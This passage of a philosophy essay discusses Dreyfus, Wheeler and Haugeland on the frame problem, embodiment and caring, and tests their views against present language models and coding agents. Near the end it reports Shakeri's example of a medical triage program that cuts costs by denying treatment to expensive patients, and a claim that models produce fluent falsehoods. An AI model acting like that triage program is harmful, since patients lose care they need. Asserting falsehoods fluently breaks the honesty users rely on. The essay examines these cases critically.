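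The pattern depends on what carrots have meant to this rabbit, and it prepares the rabbit to eat. Once the pattern has formed, the brain no longer needs the signal from the nose, and it does not have to build a description of the carrot and infer a response from it. If the action goes badly, the brain switches to another attractor. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift slightly, so each experience affects how the rabbit will respond to everything else.

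Freeman and Dreyfus deny that the attractor represents the carrot. But a pattern that regularly occurs with carrots and prepares the rabbit to eat them looks like a good candidate for an action-oriented representation, even if it depends on the rabbit's whole history.

Freeman had put his model on a computer, but Dreyfus thought this would not be enough for Heideggerian AI. What is relevant to people depends on their needs and bodies, so programmers would also have to model a body very much like ours, with our desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. Otherwise, he wrote, the project "can't get off the ground". He thought there was no chance of building such detailed models.

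### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler answered in 2008 by dividing the frame problem into how a system acts flexibly within a context and how it copes when the context may change in any number of ways. Within a context, he argued, representations need not cause trouble. The fly-inspired robot makes a map for its next movement, and since that is the only kind it can make, it never has to choose among its representations.

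This answers Dreyfus's claim that any representation brings the problem back, but only for a robot with a single task. Pak Hang Wong (2006), in a review of *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, had already objected that an action-oriented representation works because the task limits what can be relevant, whereas in everyday life one task leads to another. Wheeler (2008) concedes that special-purpose mechanisms alone do not explain how anyone moves between contexts. To explain this, he relies on continuous reciprocal causation, and he counts Freeman's rabbit brain as an example.

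Wheeler also admitted that he had paid too little attention to the background familiarity Dreyfus described. By then the two men agreed that representations do not explain how someone moves from one context to another, which is the harder half of the problem. They still disagreed about the easier half, where Wheeler thought special-purpose mechanisms were enough. The evidence for their shared view was thin, since researchers had used GasNets only for simple tasks such as steering towards a target, and a rabbit's sense of smell deals with a far narrower range of situations than a person can handle.

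### Whether science can explain Dasein

Wheeler holds that if philosophy requires something that natural science rules out, philosophy has to give way. He calls this the Muggle constraint, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. It leads him to disagree with Heidegger about animals, which Heidegger regarded as "poor in world". Wheeler replies that humans evolved from other animals, so the meaningful world people live in must have developed from simpler ones.

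Welchman thinks Heidegger would have been appalled by Wheeler's science. Wheeler's evidence that Heidegger would have accepted it is little more than one sentence of *Being and Time*, and Welchman suggests that Wheeler could simply have called his view inspired by Heidegger.

Masís objects to the project itself, using an argument from the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe. Scientists investigate what is the case, and to do so they must already understand what it is for something to be. That understanding belongs to Dasein and to the world it lives in. Science therefore presupposes that world and cannot explain it in terms of the objects found there. Masís thinks Dreyfus made the same mistake when he turned to Freeman.

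In a 2012 essay that Masís discusses, Wheeler distinguishes scientific understanding, which identifies the causes that enable people to live as they do, from philosophical understanding, which clarifies what it means to live a human life. He adds that scientific findings may lead philosophers to revise their account, which Masís considers as absurd as asking what causes a number. But even if Masís is right about revision, Ratcliffe's argument shows only that brain science would not tell us everything about Dasein, which Wheeler accepts. The argument gives no reason to think that science can't explain how a brain finds what is relevant.

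### The frame problem and present AI

Today's AI agents are neural networks that learned largely from text. They have no human body, and their designers did not give them a detailed model of one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those involving writing code to run models and serve them to users.

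These figures measure finished tasks, not the ability to find what is relevant, and an agent can fail for many other reasons. But an agent trying to find out why a program crashed has to pick out the few lines that matter from a mass of code and records, and consider what else each change affected. Nobody lists the possibilities for it in advance, the way Agre and Chapman did for Pengi. An agent could hardly finish such work if it were stuck on the frame problem.

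This counts against Dreyfus's prediction that a machine would need a model of a body like ours to act intelligently in our world. A defender could plausibly reply that the networks learned from text by people with bodies, whose needs determined what was worth writing down. But then a written record of human life can do much of what Dreyfus thought required a simulated body. Agents also write plans and notes in ordinary sentences and consult them later, and these explicit representations have not led to a regress.

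Dreyfus's older argument against symbolic AI has held up better. Researchers got this far by training networks on examples, rather than by writing rules for which facts matter in which situations. Learning from examples is closer to how Dreyfus thought people acquire skills.

Wheeler's prediction has fared badly by his own standard. He expected progress on the frame problem to come from research on bodies and environments, but it came from general-purpose networks that he would have classed as orthodox. In 2008 he named several features that limited most neural networks, including uniform units, a digital clock and signals that pass forward in an orderly sequence, and the networks behind today's agents have all of these. The agents resemble his favourite robots in one way, since they run a command, look at the result and then decide what to do next, but that loop fits the Cartesian cycle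 of sensing, representing, planning and moving just as well.

Wheeler can still defend his position by distinguishing detached thinking from fluid action in real time, a distinction Dreyfus did not make in the same way. Wheeler always allowed that orthodox models might suit detached thinking, and much research at a keyboard may be of that kind. His claims about the body concerned fluid action, such as driving or hammering, and OpenAI's figures don't bear on those claims. The figures also don't show how brains work, because a rabbit and a neural network may find what is relevant in different ways. Embodied-embedded cognitive science could therefore still be the right account of people and animals. But it has lost one of its best arguments, because Wheeler had presented the frame problem as something the orthodox approach could not handle.

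Wheeler's later work on deep learning is about the people who use it. In *Entre la transparence et l'intrusion des machines intelligentes*, he starts from the common view that a well-designed tool is transparent, meaning that its user stops noticing it, as with Heidegger's hammer. But a smart machine classifies things itself, sometimes differently from how its user would. If she has stopped noticing the machine, she won't notice these differences, and her work may suffer. Wheeler therefore looks for a way of encountering such machines that lies between transparency and intrusion.

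## Giving a damn: Haugeland on commitment and understanding

Agre and Wheeler wanted to know how an agent copes with its surroundings, while Haugeland asked what an agent needs to understand those surroundings. He began with stories a few sentences long. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he argued that a reader can make sense of a text only as part of a larger whole, and that for many texts this whole includes the reader's own life.

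### Four kinds of holism

Haugeland proposed a practical test. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes on the essay, a system passes if a text enables it to answer the questions that the text would enable competent people to answer. He then described four ways in which the meaning of a part depends on a whole, and called each a holism.

Haugeland introduced the holism of intentional interpretation mainly to set it aside. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) explains it with Haugeland's example of an unfamiliar machine that may or may not be playing chess. An observer can interpret one of its outputs as a queen move only if the earlier outputs make sense as the knight and bishop moves that led to that position.

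Common-sense holism concerns what a reader has to know. Haugeland's example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the bathtub, but anyone who has owned a raincoat knows that people leave wet ones where they can drip. This is the frame problem as it arises in reading, since another sentence can change which piece of common knowledge matters. Haugeland illustrated this in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, using Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen." The pen is presumably a playpen, because boxes don't fit into fountain pens. But if the preceding sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny enough to fit into a fountain pen.

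Haugeland illustrated situation holism with a story about Khoja, who sees the moon in a well one evening and decides it is no help to anyone down there. He throws in a hook on a rope, and the hook catches on a hidden rock. He pulls until it suddenly comes free and he lands on his back. From there he sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The story never mentions a reflection. To follow it, the reader has to keep track of what is happening and what Khoja thinks is happening.

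In existential holism, understanding a text depends on who is reading it. A friend of Haugeland's had a pet rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting simplicity or stupidity and others bashfulness. Haugeland argued that a translator can choose correctly only by appreciating her embarrassment, and that only a being with a sense of itself that matters to it and can be compromised can be embarrassed. He also used a fable of Aesop's in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off its tail. When the farmer later says that they are even and should be friends, the snake answers that neither of them can ever forget. A reader who had never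 had anything to lose would not understand why the farmer's offer was hopeless.

This is why Haugeland said that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He saw no point in starting with ordinary conversation and leaving literature for later, because he thought such things were just as common in ordinary conversation, except in a few narrow fields like chess and airline reservations.

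### Dasein and death

The essay says little about what giving a damn consists of. Haugeland found an answer in Heidegger. In "Heidegger on Being a Person" (1982), he imagined creatures that imitate one another and correct neighbours who deviate. Their behaviour settles into norms for greeting people, using hammers, spending money and so on, and these norms make something a hammer. In *Dasein Disclosed*, Haugeland (2013) says that conformist norms institute language too, like the rest of the everyday world. He took Dasein to be a shared way of life of this kind, and an individual person to be a case of it. Most interpreters identify Dasein with individual people.

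A way of life includes an understanding of being, which for Haugeland means a grasp of what is possible and impossible for things of a certain sort. Chess players know that a bishop can't move to a square of the other colour, and biologists know what can and can't happen when a cell divides. People mostly take such knowledge for granted, but it can fail. In the crises that Kuhn described, scientists keep getting results that their principles rule out, and nothing they try resolves the conflict. Haugeland interpreted what Heidegger calls death as a similar collapse, in which an understanding of being breaks down together with the way of life built on it. On this reading, being-toward-death is a readiness to give up that understanding when it fails. Haugeland thought this readiness was intensely personal, and asked, "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?"

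*Dasein Disclosed* appeared three years after Haugeland died and includes his unfinished book on Heidegger. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that he cared less about Heidegger's texts than about what they could contribute to problems about mind, language and knowledge. His account of death is very controversial as an interpretation of Heidegger, but his argument about computers doesn't depend on whether Heidegger held the idea.

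### Commitment in chess and science

In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), Haugeland used this idea to explain how anyone can be right or wrong about an object. Jackman describes the two kinds of skill involved in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. Mundane skills are for recognising and handling things, as when a chess player tells a bishop from a rook or a diagonal from a straight line. Constitutive skills are for telling whether the things she recognises accord with the standards that make the game what it is.

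Suppose a chess player sees her opponent's bishop on a white square and, a move later, on a black one. These observations conflict only because a bishop must stay on squares of one colour. So she looks for an explanation. Perhaps she misjudged the square, or somebody knocked the board. If she finds the cause, she corrects it, but if she finds none and such things keep happening, she has to give up the game, because whatever is happening isn't chess. She can't ignore the conflict, because a player who would tolerate anything on the board could never be wrong about it, and so wouldn't be dealing with bishops at all. Haugeland calls her attitude existential commitment. She holds herself responsible to the standards, insists that things meet them, and is prepared to abandon the enterprise if they don't.

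Scientists do not get to make up the rules. Their laws exclude most of the results their instruments could conceivably show, so every experiment risks a conflict between the laws and the results. In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland says that someone who didn't give a damn about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, and that astrology lacks credibility because astrologers never risk one. He calls the effort to bring theory and observation into agreement ordinary responsibility, and it usually succeeds. When it has failed for long enough, scientists need the deeper responsibility of facing the possibility that they must give up the theory.

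Here Haugeland went beyond his 1982 paper, which relied mainly on conformity. If everyone in a community treats bowing as the proper greeting, then it is the proper greeting. But a whole community can be wrong about the planets, and Haugeland rejected any account of objectivity that doesn't allow for this.

"Mind Embodied and Embedded" (1995) is about more ordinary skills. Haugeland argues that brain, body and world work together too closely for anyone to separate the mind from the body and the world. A driver gets to San Jose by picking the right road and staying on it, so the road contributes to her ability much as a memorised map would. In the interview he agrees with Dreyfus that know-how is important, and adds that the way the world is determines whether know-how succeeds.

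### The argument and its premises

Haugeland's mature argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To think about an object is to answer to standards that one can fail to meet, where the object itself determines whether one has failed.
2. Answering to such standards takes commitment and responsibility.
3. Computers have neither.
4. Therefore computers do not understand.

A computer's output can still be about something, as a map or a printed page can. Haugeland calls this derivative intentionality, because it comes from people who already understand. Original intentionality doesn't come from anyone else, and he holds that it requires responsibility.

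Animals are an obvious difficulty for Haugeland. To adapt an example of Jackman's, a wolf that stalks what looks like a distant deer and finds a cow seems to have made a mistake, though it has no commitment to anything about deer. Haugeland can answer that if the wolf reacts to deer and distant cows alike, nothing in its reactions shows whether it mistook a cow for a deer or correctly detected a deer-or-distant-cow. There is a definite mistake only if somebody insists on the standard that deer don't turn into cows.

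Research on infants suggests that this answer is too strong. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through the space that a box occupied. They apparently noticed that two things they had seen were incompatible. Haugeland's constitutive skills are supposed to detect such conflicts, yet no five-month-old is prepared to give up an understanding of physical objects. His remarks about know-how also allow skills to succeed or fail without that readiness. In the interview he says only that responsibility is a prerequisite for the kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, only humans have. If that is all he means, computers might lack a scientist's understanding and still have something like an infant's.

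It is also unclear whose commitment is needed. Helm (2017), in *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring*, points out that Haugeland never gives a clear account of existential commitment, and disputes his view that it is fundamentally an individual matter. Haugeland half concedes this when he tells Pagondiotis that science needs the deeper responsibility "at least sometimes and in some people". Most people who talk about electrons have no idea what would refute the theory and leave that question to physicists. If the community's commitment is enough for them, perhaps it is also enough for a machine that talks about electrons and accepts correction. A defender of Haugeland could reply that lay people at least care whether they are right, and give a damn about plenty of other things. That seems a good reply, but it makes the argument rest far more on caring in general than on a commitment to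 the standards of physics.

Jackman criticizes Haugeland's view that observations can conflict with one another but can never show a constitutive standard to be false, because changing the standard means changing the game. This view suits chess, but if all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland would have to conclude that there had never been any cats, whereas most of us would say we had been wrong about them. Jackman thinks standards can be mistaken too. If so, giving up a basic principle is a very large correction of one's beliefs, and it is easier to imagine a machine doing that than facing the death of its way of life.

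### Whether a machine could come to care

Haugeland's position on the third premise hardened. In 1979 he wrote that machines "(at present)" lack any personality, so that nothing can really matter to them. In 2006 he was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of taking responsibility. He offered no proof, but reasoned that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to execute whichever program has the highest priority. He considered the reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile".

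Haugeland's objection to the philosopher John Searle, in the same interview, suggests a better reply. Searle had imagined himself following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, and producing fluent Chinese without understanding any of it. Haugeland objected that Searle was only playing the part of the processor, and nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. They hoped that the whole system would. The same distinction applies to refusal. A language model can decline a request even though the processor can't refuse to run it, just as a person can disobey an order even though their neurons can't refuse to fire. The processor's inability to refuse doesn't settle whether the model's refusal involves any conscience.

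*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives a different reason to think that language models have no commitments. A committed agent can recognise when it has succeeded or failed by its own commitment, and can acknowledge or repudiate that commitment. The paper denies that language models can do this, partly because they are trained to predict the next word or part of a word, which doesn't require grasping meaning. But the training objective doesn't determine what training produces, just as natural selection favours reproduction but has produced some people who choose to be celibate.

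Haugeland gave a stronger reason in his 1979 essay, where he wrote that only a being that cares who it is, "as some sort of enduring whole", can care about guilt, achievement or death. A company may run the same language model in thousands of conversations at once, and ordinarily none of them changes the underlying network. It is hard to say what could be at stake for such a system, or even which thing it would be at stake for. But companies could build and run models differently, so this supports Haugeland's cautious position of 1979 better than his confident one of 2006.

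### Competence without caring

Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn was both a claim about what understanding is and a prediction that a machine without a sense of self would not become competent in ordinary language. The prediction has failed, unless language models have a sense of self. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT correctly took the raincoat to be wet. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of similarly ambiguous sentences, and researchers who had long used it to test common sense now concede that language models have beaten it. Lemelin agrees with Haugeland about understanding, but grants that the models appear to meet his conditions for every kind of holism except existential holism.

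Current models can also explain why the rat's owner was embarrassed and translate "sheepishly" accordingly. Haugeland's stories have been in print since 1979, so a model may have learned from discussions of them, but that can't explain success on a problem nobody had solved. The company's paper *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later.

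Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, try to save part of the prediction. They attribute models' fluent falsehoods to a lack of temporality, mood and care, which they think stabilise human understanding. For example, a model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle may describe the influence in detail, although Aristotle lived some 1,900 years earlier. They admit that the best current models are less likely to make this mistake, but say that added checks only mask the defect. This makes the theory hard to test, since errors count in its favour and successes don't count against it. They also argue that a model can't decline to answer because it always has to produce more text, but it can decline by writing "I don't know".

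The claim about what understanding is does not depend on performance. Many people think a machine could understand in its own way, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Lemelin replies that caring transforms people's language skills, rather than being added to skills they share with machines, so a biologist reading about cells and a model processing the same text are doing different things. The biologist is dealing with cells, and what she finds may upset her project and her idea of who she is. On Lemelin's view, there are no cells for the model to be right or wrong about.

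John McCarthy, who helped to formulate the original frame problem, objected to such views in a draft review of Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1987). He wrote that anyone who denies intelligence to a machine that can pretend to be a person "has a non-empirical criterion for intelligence", which makes scientific discussion difficult. The charge fits Lemelin, who allows that the outputs may be equivalent, but it fits the younger Haugeland less well. In the interview, Haugeland contrasts himself with Searle, who argued that symbolic AI programs would not understand even if they worked beautifully, whereas Haugeland had pointed out that they did not work. Now that machines do handle language, Haugeland's defenders need an argument like Searle's, and the argument from responsibility is the best one he left them. More test results are unlikely to settle whether it succeeds.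 Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the dispute over these systems stems from deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) tries to explain some failures of AI systems by their absence of care. A medical triage program designed to reduce costs may do so by denying treatment to expensive patients, and it can't question whether reducing costs was the right goal. Shakeri grants that managers and bureaucracies often behave the same way, but thinks that a manager can at least feel that something is wrong. The usual technical explanation is that the designers chose the wrong objective. Shakeri doesn't claim to replace this explanation, so it is unclear what care adds to it. A language model asked to design such a program may well object to the plan, and Shakeri would have to say that it does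 so without caring about the outcome.

Brian Cantwell Smith puts Haugeland's claim to more practical use in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do well "reckoning", and reserves "judgment" for thought that is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for the result. He thought machine learning would not lead to judgment, and worried that people would rely on reckoning where they needed judgment. Reckoning was enough for the local smoothing conjecture, because mathematicians had settled what counts as a proof and Lean would have rejected a faulty step whether or not the model cared. A patient who asks a model about a lump has no such checker, so if the model doesn't care whether its answer is right, it matters a good deal whether anyone else checks it.
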